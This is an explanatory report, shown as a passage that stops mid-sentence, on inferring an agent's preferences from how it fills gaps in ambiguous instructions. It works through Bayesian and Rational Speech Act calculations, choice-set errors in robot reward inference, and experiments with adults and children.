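# Inferring an agent's preferences from how it resolves ambiguous or underspecified instructions

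## The question and the ideas it rests on

When an instruction leaves something open, whoever carries it out has to choose how to fill the gap, and an observer can treat that choice as evidence of what they prefer. Linguists and psychologists have studied this inference mostly with small games about coloured shapes. Researchers in artificial intelligence study a closely related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rewards an agent pursues from its actions.

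In one such game, three objects are on display, and two of them, a striped cloud and a polka-dotted circle, are red. A speaker says "red", and the listener takes the striped cloud. What can the speaker now infer about the listener?

The speaker can learn something from the listener's choice of the striped red cloud over the dotted red circle, though less than it may seem. The listener may like clouds better than circles, or stripes better than dots, and Achimova, Scontras and colleagues (2023), in *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games*, report that people who see this scene lean towards both conclusions. A single choice cannot separate the two, because the chosen object was both striped and a cloud. The speaker learns nothing about the listener's taste for red, since both candidates were red, or about the third object, since the instruction ruled it out. Bavard,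 Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that choices show the direction of a preference but little of its strength, for which decision time is a better guide. It is also possible that the listener chose the cloud only because it was in the middle, as some people do.

### Two ways an instruction can fall short

The partner is the person or system that receives the instruction and acts on it. The observer is the person who watches how the partner fills the gap, and is often the one who gave the instruction. The permitted options are the available options that literally satisfy the instruction, which here are the two red objects.

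An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit two or more of the available options. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* gives the example of a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. An instruction is underspecified when its meaning is clear but it leaves some feature of the action open. "Slice the loaf", with one loaf on the board, makes it clear what to do but leaves the thickness of the slices up to whoever holds the knife. There is no sharp border between the two, and the same reasoning applies to both. The main practical difference is that the observer can list the two possible fish dishes but faces a whole range of possible thicknesses.

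Linguists use "ambiguous" more narrowly. In *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, Wasow calls an expression ambiguous if it has more than one distinct meaning, and vague if it has a single meaning that can't be specified precisely. "Trillion" is ambiguous because dictionaries define it as either 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup>, and vague because people also use it loosely for any very large quantity. By that standard, "red" in the game is not ambiguous, since everyone knows what it means, but it has several possible referents. *Bayesian inference in dialogue* classes this as referential ambiguity, the kind that matters most in what follows.

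### The reference game

The scene with the red cloud is a version of the reference game. In the ordinary version, which *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* describes, a speaker sends a message to point out one of several objects that both players can see, and the listener has to identify the object. The experimenter often restricts which messages the speaker may send. The listener can be right or wrong, and the researcher wants to know how people identify the right object from a message that gives little information.

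Achimova and colleagues use the same objects for a different purpose. The speaker uses a word to ask the listener to choose an object, and any object that fits the word is a correct choice. The objects vary in shape (cloud, circle or square), texture (solid, striped or polka-dotted) and colour (red, green or blue). Participants take the speaker's role. They see the three objects, the word and the listener's choice, then use sliders to rate how much they think the listener likes, for example, each shape or each colour. The listener is a simulated character with a name and an avatar, and the experimenters program her always to choose the object that fits the word and has her favourite feature. The experimenters therefore know her preferences in advance, unlike anyone observing a real person.

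The game's simplicity makes it convenient, but is also the reason to be careful with it. Few people have feelings about striped clouds, and the simulated listener has no history with the speaker and never tries to work out what the speaker would like her to take. In a kitchen or an office, feelings about the objects, a shared history, and guesses about the speaker's wishes can all make it harder to infer a listener's preferences from her choice.

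### Preferences and choice priors

In the fish example, the person who hears the request will probably pass the dish nearer to themselves, reasoning that the guest is unlikely to ask for one already within reach. This choice resolves the ambiguity, but an observer who concluded from it that the hearer preferred that fish would be wrong.

This report uses a more neutral term, "choice prior", for the partner's tendency to pick each option before any instruction narrows the options, whatever causes that tendency. One possible cause is a preference, meaning that the partner would rather have or bring about one thing than another. Other possible causes are habit, the position of the objects, and the partner's beliefs about them. Someone who always takes the middle object, for example, has a strong choice prior but may have no preference. In Brochhagen's model in *Signaling Under Uncertainty*,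 a listener's prior instead represents how readily each interpretation comes to mind.

Achimova and colleagues ask their participants about the listener's "preferences", but they concede that the task is too abstract to show whether preferences or other factors explain the choices. They therefore use the term "choice priors". Strictly, an observer in a reference game recovers a choice prior and needs a further argument to infer a preference from it.

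When an agent is trying to help, its choice may reflect deference, a guess at what the asker wants, rather than its own preferences. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, discuss an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an actor tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and goldfish crackers with disgust, then held out a hand to a small child and asked, "Can you give me some?" Most of the children themselves preferred the crackers. Broccoli made up 12.5 percent of the offers among 14-month-olds and 69 percent among 18-month-olds. An observer could infer the younger children's own tastes from what they offered. The older children mostly showed deference, so an observer who concluded that broccoli was their favourite food would have been wrong.

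### Bayes' rule

Two formulas carry most of the reasoning. The first, Bayes' rule, states how far an observer's beliefs should move after a choice. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the partner, such as "likes clouds better than circles", let *u* be the instruction, and let *a* be the option that the partner takes. Then

$$P(h \mid a, u) = \frac{P(a \mid h, u)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid h', u)\,P(h')}$$

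*P(h)* is the probability the observer gave the hypothesis before seeing the choice, and *P(a | h, u)* is the probability of the choice if the hypothesis were true. The observer multiplies the two, does the same for every rival hypothesis *h′*, and divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the observer's probabilities after seeing the choice. This form of the rule assumes that the instruction itself carries no information about the partner, which is reasonable when the observer picked the instruction.

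The word "prior" now has two uses that are easy to confuse. *P(h)* is the observer's prior, which describes what the observer believes about the partner. The choice prior belongs to the partner and is what the observer wants to infer.

The formula implies that a choice changes the observer's beliefs only if its probability differs between hypotheses. If the speaker had named a feature that only one object had, the same response would have been certain under every hypothesis, and the posterior would equal the prior.

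### The noisy choice rule

Bayes' rule needs a figure for *P(a | h, u)*, and here the observer has to assume something about how preferences turn into actions. The simplest assumption is that the partner always takes the best-liked option. It is brittle, because one careless pick would then rule out a true hypothesis for good. Most of the literature assumes instead that people choose better-liked options more often, but not always:

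$$P(a \mid h, u) = \frac{e^{\beta U_h(a)}}{\sum_{b \in O(u)} e^{\beta U_h(b)}}$$

*U<sub>h</sub>(a)* is the utility of option *a*, or how much the partner would like *a* if *h* were true. *O(u)* is the set of permitted options. The parameter *β*, which is zero or greater, sets how reliably the partner follows its preferences. When *β* is zero, the partner picks at random, and as *β* grows, it gets closer to always picking its favourite. With two permitted options and *β* set to 1, a partner who likes both equally picks each half the time. If one option is better by one unit of utility, the partner picks it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is better by two units, about 88 percent.

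The rule has different names in different fields. Psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, while *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, calls it the Boltzmann model of noisily-rational behavior when the options are whole trajectories. Lucas and colleagues take it from econometrics, where it is part of a model that researchers have applied to purchases of cars and refrigerators.

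They also explain where the exponential comes from. Suppose the partner always takes the option they value most, but values some features that the observer cannot see. If those hidden values follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the result is the noisy choice rule. The noise can therefore reflect what the observer doesn't know as well as carelessness by the partner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including that finding the best option takes effort, and a partner with limited energy will make only part of that effort.

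Lucas and colleagues also assume that an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features. The partner's utility for the striped red cloud is then their utility for stripes plus their utility for red plus their utility for clouds. Red adds the same amount to both permitted options, so it cancels out of the formula, which is why the speaker in the opening case learned nothing about colour.

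What a choice reveals depends as much on the partner's other options, which enter through the sum in the denominator, as on the option chosen. Even small children seem to grasp this. In an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues that Lucas and colleagues reanalyse, a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box, and three- and four-year-olds then had to pick the toy that the puppet liked. On average, they picked the disc 0.96 times out of two when the box held only discs, and 1.67 times when discs made up 18 percent of the box.

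Under the rule, the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, which is especially convenient for interpreting responses to instructions. If an instruction excludes every object that isn't red, the partner's relative preferences among the red objects don't change, and what the observer learns from them about clouds and circles should also hold for a larger set of objects. The same property is a known weakness when options resemble each other. Suppose that the permitted objects are a circle and two nearly identical clouds, and that the partner doesn't care which shape it takes. The rule gives the circle one chance in three, but a partner who thinks of the clouds as a single option would take the circle half the time. An observer who ignores this problem will wrongly infer that the partner prefers circles. *LESS is More* surveys repairs, including a rule in which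 a person first chooses an attribute and then picks an option that has it.

### From a defect to a source of information

Ambiguity is widespread in language, which is a problem for the view that it is simply a flaw. Wasow cites a computer system that found 455 ways to parse one fairly simple sentence about product sales, and he sees little if any evidence that languages have grown less ambiguous over time. Yet for a long time most writers on language would have found it odd to look for any use in an unclear instruction. The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxims for cooperative speakers included "Avoid ambiguity". The intuition, as Wasow explains it, is that a listener faced with several meanings has to do extra work to choose one and may choose wrongly. Noam Chomsky went further and took ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

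A later view is that ambiguity, supposedly a defect, saves effort. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, give two arguments for this. First, context already reduces the listener's uncertainty about what the speaker means, so a language that was unambiguous even out of context would use effort to convey information the listener already has. Second, some words are easier to say and understand than others, so it is efficient to give the easy ones several meanings and rely on context to distinguish them. The alphabet that pilots use shows that clarity can take more effort, since names like "Bravo" for B are hard to confuse but take longer to say.

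In *On the purpose of ambiguous utterances*, Scontras, Achimova and colleagues (2019) proposed that ambiguity has the further benefit of helping speakers learn something about listeners' private knowledge, meaning their opinions, beliefs and preferences. Listeners must draw on that knowledge when the words do not settle the meaning, so a speaker can draw inferences about it from their interpretations. The group built this idea into a Rational Speech Act model, a probabilistic model in which speakers and listeners choose and interpret words by reasoning about each other, and tested its predictions on people who did not know the hypothesis.

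The two benefits arise under nearly opposite conditions. The efficiency argument of Piantadosi and colleagues requires the speaker and listener to have similar expectations and use context in similar ways; otherwise the listener cannot recover what the speaker left out. The benefit that Scontras and colleagues describe arises only when the speaker does not know what the listener will choose, because the speaker would learn nothing from a choice they could predict.

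Brochhagen's model drops the assumption that speakers and listeners share expectations. Its speakers switch to a safer message when they are unsure how a listener will take an ambiguous one. This makes sense for a speaker who wants to get a particular point across, but the same uncertainty gives a speaker who wants to learn about the listener a reason to use the ambiguous message. Speakers in ordinary life may lean towards safety. Brochhagen cites an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which people tended to avoid the plain word "bat" for one of several baseball bats of different sizes, but avoided it less when the other bat was the flying kind. The red cloud case also depends on one label covering several objects of the same kind, so an observer may have to wait a while for revealing gaps to turn up in conversation.

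### What remains to be settled

The proposal raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can make the inference. The reference game is a good way to test this because the experimenter knows the simulated listener's preferences and can check the observer's answer against them.

Second, the observer must make assumptions that the formulas don't supply. The observer has to list the preferences worth considering, decide how reliably the partner acts on them, and have grounds for thinking that the partner followed its own preferences when it filled the gap in the instruction. Under different assumptions, the same choice of a striped cloud supports a different conclusion.

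The third question is how much any of this helps in learning what a person values, rather than which of two shapes they pick. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that what motivates people does not reduce entirely to bare preferences or a utility function. Someone who slices a loaf thin may like thin toast, or may think it wrong to waste bread. Either motive produces the same slices, but only the second indicates what that person would want done with the leftovers.

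## Calculating what one choice reveals

To infer a partner's preferences from one choice, the observer lists the permitted options and the preferences the partner might have. The observer then uses the noisy choice rule to calculate how likely the choice would be under each preference, and Bayes' rule to turn those likelihoods into a probability for each preference. The arithmetic is easy, but the two lists are harder to get right because the formulas produce an answer even when a list leaves out something important.

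### A worked example

A red cloud, a red circle and a blue square are on a table. The observer says "red", and the partner takes the cloud.

Assuming that the partner understood the instruction and meant to follow it, the permitted options are the cloud and the circle. The observer considers three hypotheses: the partner prefers clouds, circles or squares. Knowing nothing else about the partner, the observer gives each a probability of 1/3.

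The observer then has to state how each preference would make the partner choose. Suppose that a partner gives its favourite shape a weight of 0.8 and the other two shapes 0.1 each, and that its chance of taking an object is proportional to the weight. In the noisy choice rule, this corresponds to a *β* of about 2.1 if the partner likes its favourite better by one unit of utility. The square is out, so the observer rescales the other two weights to add up to one. The probability of taking the cloud is then:

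- 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.889 if the partner prefers clouds
- 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.111 if the partner prefers circles
- 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 if the partner prefers squares

For clouds, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{clouds} \mid \text{cloud}, \text{“red”}) = \frac{0.889 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.889 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.111 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.593$$

The same calculation gives 0.074 for circles and 0.333 for squares.

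The choice does not change the probability that the partner prefers squares. With no square available, a partner who prefers squares would pick the cloud half the time, which is also how often the observer expected the cloud after averaging over all three hypotheses. The odds that the partner prefers clouds rather than circles have risen from even to eight to one. A choice like this reveals only relative preference among the permitted options.

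The probability for squares stays the same only because clouds and circles started with equal probabilities. If the observer had started with 0.2 for clouds, 0.5 for circles and 0.3 for squares, the choice of the cloud would raise squares to 0.391, even though no square was on offer, because the choice is strong evidence against circles, which had the highest starting probability. Repeating the choice also changes the probability for squares, which falls to 0.238 if the observer starts with 1/3 for each shape and the partner takes the cloud after "red" twice.

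Both movements come from the assumption that someone who prefers squares is indifferent between clouds and circles, so neither is direct evidence about squares. A partner who likes squares best and clouds second might take the cloud every time, but the observer's list of hypotheses doesn't include that partner. The observer could add it, but would then have more hypotheses to tell apart.

The same table of objects gives different results with other instructions. If the observer says "blue", the partner can only take the square. All three hypotheses give that choice a probability of 1, so all three stay at 1/3. If the observer says "take any" and the partner takes the cloud, the likelihoods are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. These already sum to 1 and the priors are equal, so the posterior probabilities are the same. This time the partner has passed over a square, and the probability that it prefers squares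 falls from 1/3 to 0.1.

An observer who sees a further choice can use the first posterior as the new prior, as the model in *Bayesian inference in dialogue* does from trial to trial. Suppose that after "red" and the cloud, the observer lays out a blue cloud, a blue square and a red circle, says "blue", and the partner again takes the cloud. The likelihood of this choice is 0.889 if the partner prefers clouds, 0.5 if circles and 0.111 if squares. The partner has now chosen the cloud over each of the other shapes, and the posterior is 0.877 for clouds and 0.062 each for circles and squares.

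### The Rational Speech Act version

So far, "red" has only ruled out the square. Listeners often infer more from a word by asking why the speaker chose it over another. The RSA model describes this reasoning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the basic version, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, as three layers.

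At the bottom is a literal listener, *L*<sub>0</sub>, who goes only by what the word means. Above it is a speaker, *S*<sub>1</sub>, who wants to point out a particular object and picks a word by predicting how the literal listener would take it. At the top is a pragmatic listener, *L*<sub>1</sub>, who hears the word and works out which object such a speaker probably had in mind:

$$P_{L_0}(a \mid u) \propto P_{L_0}(a)\,\mathrm{fits}(u, a)$$

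$$P_{S_1}(u \mid a) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(a \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$P_{L_1}(a \mid u) \propto P_{L_1}(a)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid a)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each option's value on the right-hand side by the total for all options gives probabilities. The term fits(*u*, *a*) is 1 if word *u* is true of object *a* and 0 otherwise. *C(u)* is the cost of the word, such as the effort of saying it. The parameter *α* plays the same role for the speaker's words as *β* does for the partner's choices, so a speaker with a high *α* nearly always picks the most useful word. *P*<sub>*L*0</sub>(*a*) and *P*<sub>*L*1</sub>(*a*) are the listeners' priors over the objects. The literal listener's prior is usually flat, meaning every object starts out equally likely.

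Scontras and colleagues illustrate the layers with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word, all words cost the same, and *α* is 1. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of one half. "Circle" always identifies the blue circle, while "blue" does so half the time, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares one half with one third and concludes that the speaker means the square with probability 0.6. If *α* is 2, that probability rises to 0.71.

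The listener's prior can overturn this conclusion. If the listener thought beforehand that the circle was twice as likely as the square, the circle would still be more likely, with a probability of 0.57. *Language understanding as Bayesian inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on the model, describes this prior as the object's salience and says it can also capture general knowledge about the world.

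In the ordinary reference game, the modeller supplies the listener's prior and the model predicts the listener's choice. An observer who wants to learn about a partner has the opposite problem, since the choice is plain to see and the prior is unknown. Achimova, Scontras and others reworked the model for this purpose in *Learning about others* (2022), as Achimova and colleagues recount. In the notation used here, the listener's choice prior becomes *P(a | h)*, the weight that a partner with preference *h* would give to object *a*, and a further layer on top infers *h*:

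$$P_{L_1}(a \mid u, h) \propto P(a \mid h)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid a)$$

$$P_{\text{observer}}(h \mid u, a) \propto P(h)\,P_{L_1}(a \mid u, h)$$

The second line is Bayes' rule again. The group's code, *CognitiveModeling/priorinference* (Butz, Elkersh and colleagues, 2021), includes this full version and a simpler one. The simpler one leaves out the speaker's choice of words and replaces *P*<sub>*S*1</sub>(*u* | *a*) with fits(*u*, *a*), as the cloud example did.

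For the red cloud and the red circle, the two versions agree. The speaker could have identified either object by its shape, so "red" does not favour either. The versions disagree in the scene with the two blue objects. Suppose the observer thinks the partner equally likely to prefer squares or circles, with a weight of 0.8 for the favourite shape and 0.2 for the other. After "blue", the simple version gives a probability of 0.8 that the partner prefers whichever shape they take. In the full version, taking the square raises the probability that they prefer squares only to 0.76, because they may have taken it because of the wording. Taking the circle goes against the wording, so it raises the probability that they prefer circles to 0.84.

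The right version depends on how the partner understood the instruction. If the partner took "blue" as a request for anything blue, they had no hidden target to guess, and the simple version is correct. If they took it as a clue to one particular object, the full version is closer. An observer can avoid having to choose between the versions by making clear to the partner that any object that fits will do.

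Unlike the cloud example, the code also includes the hypothesis that the listener has no preference. This is in *pragmaticSpeaker*, the function that carries out the last step of the full version. After "red", an observer could not tell a listener with no preference from one who prefers squares, since both would take the cloud half the time. The instruction "take any" would separate them, because a listener with no preference would take the cloud one time in three, compared with one time in ten for a listener who prefers squares.

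### How an erratic partner weakens the inference

The weight of 0.8 was an assumption about how consistently the partner follows its preferences. The table below shows the same calculation for "red" and the cloud with other weights. In each row, the two less-liked shapes share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight of the favourite shape | Clouds | Circles | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
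| 0.8 | 0.593 | 0.074 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The observer learns almost nothing from a partner that picks almost at random. Even if the partner always picks its favourite of the available objects, the probability that it likes clouds best is only two in three, because no square was available and the partner might prefer squares.

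The observer usually has to guess the weight, and a wrong guess distorts the result. If the observer assumes 0.8 and the true weight is 0.4, the observer will put clouds at 0.593 when the evidence supports only 0.381. The observer can't detect this mistake from one choice, but could if the partner switched between clouds and circles on repeated trials.

In *R/SRSA_StratUttOptimization.R*, which holds the simple version's calculations, a "softness" parameter plays this role, but in the opposite direction to *β*. At zero the listener always picks her preferred object, and as softness grows towards infinity she becomes equally likely to pick any of them. A second parameter controls how likely the listener is to ignore the instruction. At zero she obeys it fully, while at infinity she is as likely to take a green or blue object as a red one after hearing "red".

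Disobedience and softness affect the answer differently. Suppose that after "red" the partner still gives the blue square a tenth of its usual weight. If the partner then chooses the cloud, the probability of a preference for clouds is 0.653, for circles 0.082 and for squares 0.265. A preference for squares is less likely than under strict obedience, because a partner who badly wanted the square might have taken it despite the instruction. If the partner ignored the instruction altogether, the probabilities would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same as for "take any". So an observer who wrongly assumes strict obedience will learn too little from a partner who follows the instruction.

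### When a choice teaches nothing

In their first experiment, Achimova and colleagues included trials with only one permitted option, like "blue" in the cloud example, as uninformative fillers. In their second, where participants chose the word themselves, they left out scenes in which no two of the three objects shared a feature, because any word would have picked out a single object. They also left out scenes with three identical objects.

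In other fillers in the first experiment, the permitted options shared the feature of interest. For example, the question might be about colour when the word "round" fits two red objects. The choice between them may still reveal a texture preference if one is striped and the other solid. Whether a response is informative therefore depends on both the instruction and what the observer wants to know.

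Equal probabilities across a feature's values don't establish that a partner is indifferent to that feature. *R/SRSA_StratUttOptimization.R* includes a sample output in which circles have a probability of 1 among the shapes, and every colour and texture has 0.33. The accompanying comment describes this as the speaker inferring that the listener has no preference for colour or texture. But 0.33 is also the starting probability, and the code assigns it to any feature value that doesn't appear in the scene. On these figures alone, the speaker has learned nothing about colour or texture, and the listener could strongly prefer red. To conclude that a partner is indifferent, the observer needs to include indifference among the hypotheses and see choices that would have been different if the partner had a preference.

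### Options the partner never considered

The denominator of the choice rule should include only the objects the partner considered, but the observer fills it in from the objects on the table. Suppose the circle was behind a cup and the partner never saw it. After hearing "red", the partner knew of only one option, the cloud, and was certain to take it under every hypothesis. The correct posterior is therefore 1/3 for each hypothesis, but the observer, who could see both objects, calculates 0.593 for clouds.

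Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this error in robots that learn people's preferences from their behavior. In their example, a shop has two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

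The error is sometimes easy to detect. If a person does something that the robot thought impossible, the robot's list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe default behaviour. An observer has the same kind of warning when a partner takes the blue square after "red". The error is harder to detect when the choice is on both lists, because everything looks normal.

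The researchers measured how much harm these cases do by running simulations in four small grid worlds, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated human demonstrated the best path in its own set. A simulated robot then inferred how much the human cared about lava and about time, once assuming the correct set and once assuming a wrong one. The researchers compared the robot's confidence in the two results and its regret, which is how much worse it did, by the human's true standards, when it planned from the wrong set. They sorted the errors by how the two sets overlapped and by whether the human had access to the best path in either set.

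| Robot's assumed set | Best path | Robot's typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the human's paths | In both sets | Too high | 0.04 |
| Adds paths the human didn't have | In both sets | Too low | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | In both sets | Too high | −0.001 |
| Adds paths the human didn't have | Only in the robot's set | Too low | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only in the robot's set | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

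Median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. Negative regret means the mistake helped, by making the robot more confident of something that happened to be true. The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the human would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average over both is zero. The gains and losses cancel only if both kinds of mistake are equally common, so they don't cancel for an observer who always errs in the same direction.

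The last row is far worse than the others, with a maximum regret of 24.7. Here the human has only bad paths to choose from and picks the least bad, but every other path in the robot's set may be better. When they are, the robot concludes that the human deliberately chose the worst path, and it infers the opposite of the human's actual preferences. In one case, it inferred that a human who disliked both lava and delay wanted as much of each as possible.

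Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards a larger set, since that makes the worst row less likely. They base this advice on sets mostly drawn at random, which they concede is unrealistic, and their more lifelike examples point to its limits. The robot in the peanut shop assumed too many options. So did the robot in an additional experiment, where the human considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and its regret was 0.666. Assuming a larger set is especially risky when the person noticed only one option, because that option can be the worst in the robot's set.

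The observer with the cloud and the circle can make the most damaging form of the same mistake. Suppose the instruction is "take any" and the partner prefers squares but doesn't notice the square. This partner will take the cloud half the time. When it does, the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to a preference for clouds and 0.1 to a preference for squares, the correct answer.

An observer can give each list a probability instead of committing to one. In the case of the hidden circle, suppose there is an even chance that the partner saw the circle after hearing "red". The likelihood of the cloud under each hypothesis is then halfway between the original figure and 1, which gives 0.944, 0.556 and 0.75. The posterior is 0.420 for clouds, 0.247 for circles and 0.333 for squares, so the choice still favours clouds but much less strongly. The observer could also ask whether the partner saw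 the circle. Freedman and colleagues similarly propose that robots could check their list with the person whenever a choice looks unrealistic.

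## How well people make the inference

The calculations so far assume an ideal observer who considers every hypothesis and makes no mistakes. To see how close people come to this, psychologists show them someone's choices and ask what that person likes. Toddlers can make a simple version of the inference, and adults do well with a single choice but much worse when they have to combine several.

### A single choice

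Achimova and colleagues describe an experiment, published by their group in 2022, in which participants judged a listener's preferences from one choice. According to *Prior inference* (2021), the public record of the data, participants answered with sliders, as in the game described earlier, but both the speaker and the listener were simulated characters. The experimenters told participants that the listener might prefer some features to others, such as red to green.

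Sliders suit this question because Bayes' rule rarely gives a plain yes or no. A participant can set one to a degree of belief, such as the 0.593 for clouds in the earlier example, and researchers can compare that setting with a model's probability. Achimova and colleagues report that their RSA model predicted the answers quantitatively, not only the general lean towards clouds and stripes.

This result shows that people reason much as the model does, but not that they infer preferences correctly. After one choice of a striped cloud, the best anyone could do was divide their confidence between a preference for clouds and a preference for stripes. The experimenters had also given participants the most important hypothesis, that the listener's preferences might explain her choice. An observer outside the laboratory has to think of that explanation unprompted.

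### Combining several choices

Several choices can reveal a preference that one choice leaves unclear, so the first experiment in the 2023 paper showed participants four choices by each listener. Achimova and colleagues recruited 55 people online through Prolific, and each participant met four simulated listeners in turn. After every choice, the participant set sliders for one kind of feature, such as the colors red, green and blue. After the fourth choice, the experimenters revealed whether the participant had judged that listener correctly.

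The researchers scored only the order of the sliders. Settings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 counted as a full ranking, and settings of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would have counted as the same one. The scores therefore show what people concluded but not how sure they were.

For two of the four listeners, the evidence was enough to establish a full ranking. The participant might see the listener choose red over green in one trial and green over blue in another. No trial made her choose between red and blue, so the participant had to deduce that she preferred red. This deduction assumes that her preferences form a consistent order, as the simulated listeners' did. For the other two listeners, the participant saw red chosen over green and over blue. This partial ranking identifies the favourite directly but leaves the order of green and blue unknown.

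Three colours have six possible rankings, ignoring ties. If the listener always takes the colour she prefers, seeing her take red over green rules out three of them, and seeing her take green over blue rules out two more, leaving only the correct ranking. The evidence for a partial ranking leaves two possibilities, both with red first. A perfect observer would name the favourite every time in both conditions.

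The other two trials for each listener were fillers, either uninformative, as described above, or redundant, repeating information from the important trials. Each participant saw every combination of ranking and filler, in random order.

Participants named the favourite for about half of the listeners with full rankings and 86 percent of those with partial ones. For comparison, a very forgetful observer would remember only the last informative choice and guess where the remaining colour belongs. Red comes out on top in two of the three rankings that fit a last choice of red over green, and in one of the three that fit green over blue. The table assumes that each of these choices came last equally often.

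| Evidence shown | Random guess | Remembers only the last informative choice | Participants | Perfect observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.33 | 0.50 | about 0.50 | 1 |
| Partial ranking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |

Participants clearly did better than the forgetful observer with partial rankings, but on average did no better with full rankings. In the full-ranking case, participants had an average of 1.94 of the three pairs of colours in the right order at the end, while the forgetful observer would average 2. This comparison is slightly unfair to participants because the scoring treated a tie as an error.

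These averages don't prove that everyone forgot, because they would look the same if some participants combined the evidence perfectly while others drew the wrong conclusion from it. Separate evidence suggests that people carry something over from one trial to the next. *Bayesian inference in dialogue* reports that, in an earlier four-trial game, a model that carried its posterior from trial to trial predicted people's answers better than one that started afresh each time.

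Participants had little trouble with the individual choices. Their slider settings usually matched what the latest trial showed, which suggests they were paying attention and understood the task. They struggled to keep earlier evidence in mind, and repetition helped. The odds of naming the favourite were about a third as high with uninformative fillers as with redundant ones.

After seeing red chosen over green and later green chosen over blue, some participants mistakenly rated green above red. This looks like a recency bias, in which people give too much weight to the latest evidence. However, the difference between the two orders of presentation was only marginal (*p* = 0.064), so the bias remains uncertain.

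The wording of the instructions may explain some of the gap between the two conditions, as well as the apparent recency bias. Participants were told that the listener always chose her favourite, meaning her favourite of the available objects, but Achimova and colleagues concede that some may have taken it to mean her favourite overall. On that reading, a listener who took green over blue must like green best of all, so participants who moved green to the top were following the instructions. The partial rankings avoided this problem because the listener took red both times, so both readings gave the same answer.

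The participants also had only four trials to learn from and no hint about how the preferences were structured, which made the task very hard. Achimova and colleagues compare it with a task by Baker and colleagues, who asked people to infer an agent's food preferences from its route between food trucks. In one of those experiments, participants knew from the start that the agent preferred one food to a second and both to a third, so they had a structure to fit the evidence into. Experiments on rankings of seven items can run to 300 or even 500 trials. An observer who watches a partner over weeks has more evidence but also more time to forget it, so it would help to write the choices down.

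### Choices made without an instruction

People can make a similar inference when nobody has given an instruction, because a choice from any limited set of options can reveal what someone prefers. They rely on the everyday expectation that other people will generally choose what brings them more utility, which Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the naive utility calculus.

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* that preschoolers and even 20-month-olds consider what a person could have picked when inferring that person's preferences. In the toddler experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, an adult took five toys of one kind out of a box and played with them happily. The toddlers concluded that she preferred those toys if they made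 up 18 percent of the box, but not if they made up 82 percent.

This is sensible given the odds. Someone who draws five toys from a large box without looking will get all five of the common kind about 37 percent of the time, so that result needs no special explanation. They will get all five of the rare kind only about once in 5,000 tries. The adult looked equally happy in both cases, so the toddlers could not have inferred her preference from her expression.

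Lucas and colleagues report that the preschoolers who watched the squirrel puppet scored 1.29 out of two when half the toys were discs, between the 0.96 and 1.67 already mentioned. Guessing among the three toys would give 0.67, so the children favoured the disc somewhat even when they scored 0.96, with only discs in the box and no choice for the puppet to make, perhaps because they had just seen one. The evidence that they were inferring a preference is the rise in scores as discs became rarer.

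Children also have to decide how widely a preference applies. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found that preschoolers took one person's choices to reveal only that person's taste. An observer with a single partner needs the same caution, because that partner's choice of a cloud is no evidence that other people like clouds.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports the most detailed test with adults. "Inverse decision-making" means using Bayes' rule and a model of how people choose to infer their preferences from their choices. In the study, 85 students were given 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made from one to five options. The chosen option always included an item called X. The items were sweets for about half the students and electric shocks to different parts of the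 body for the rest. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it.

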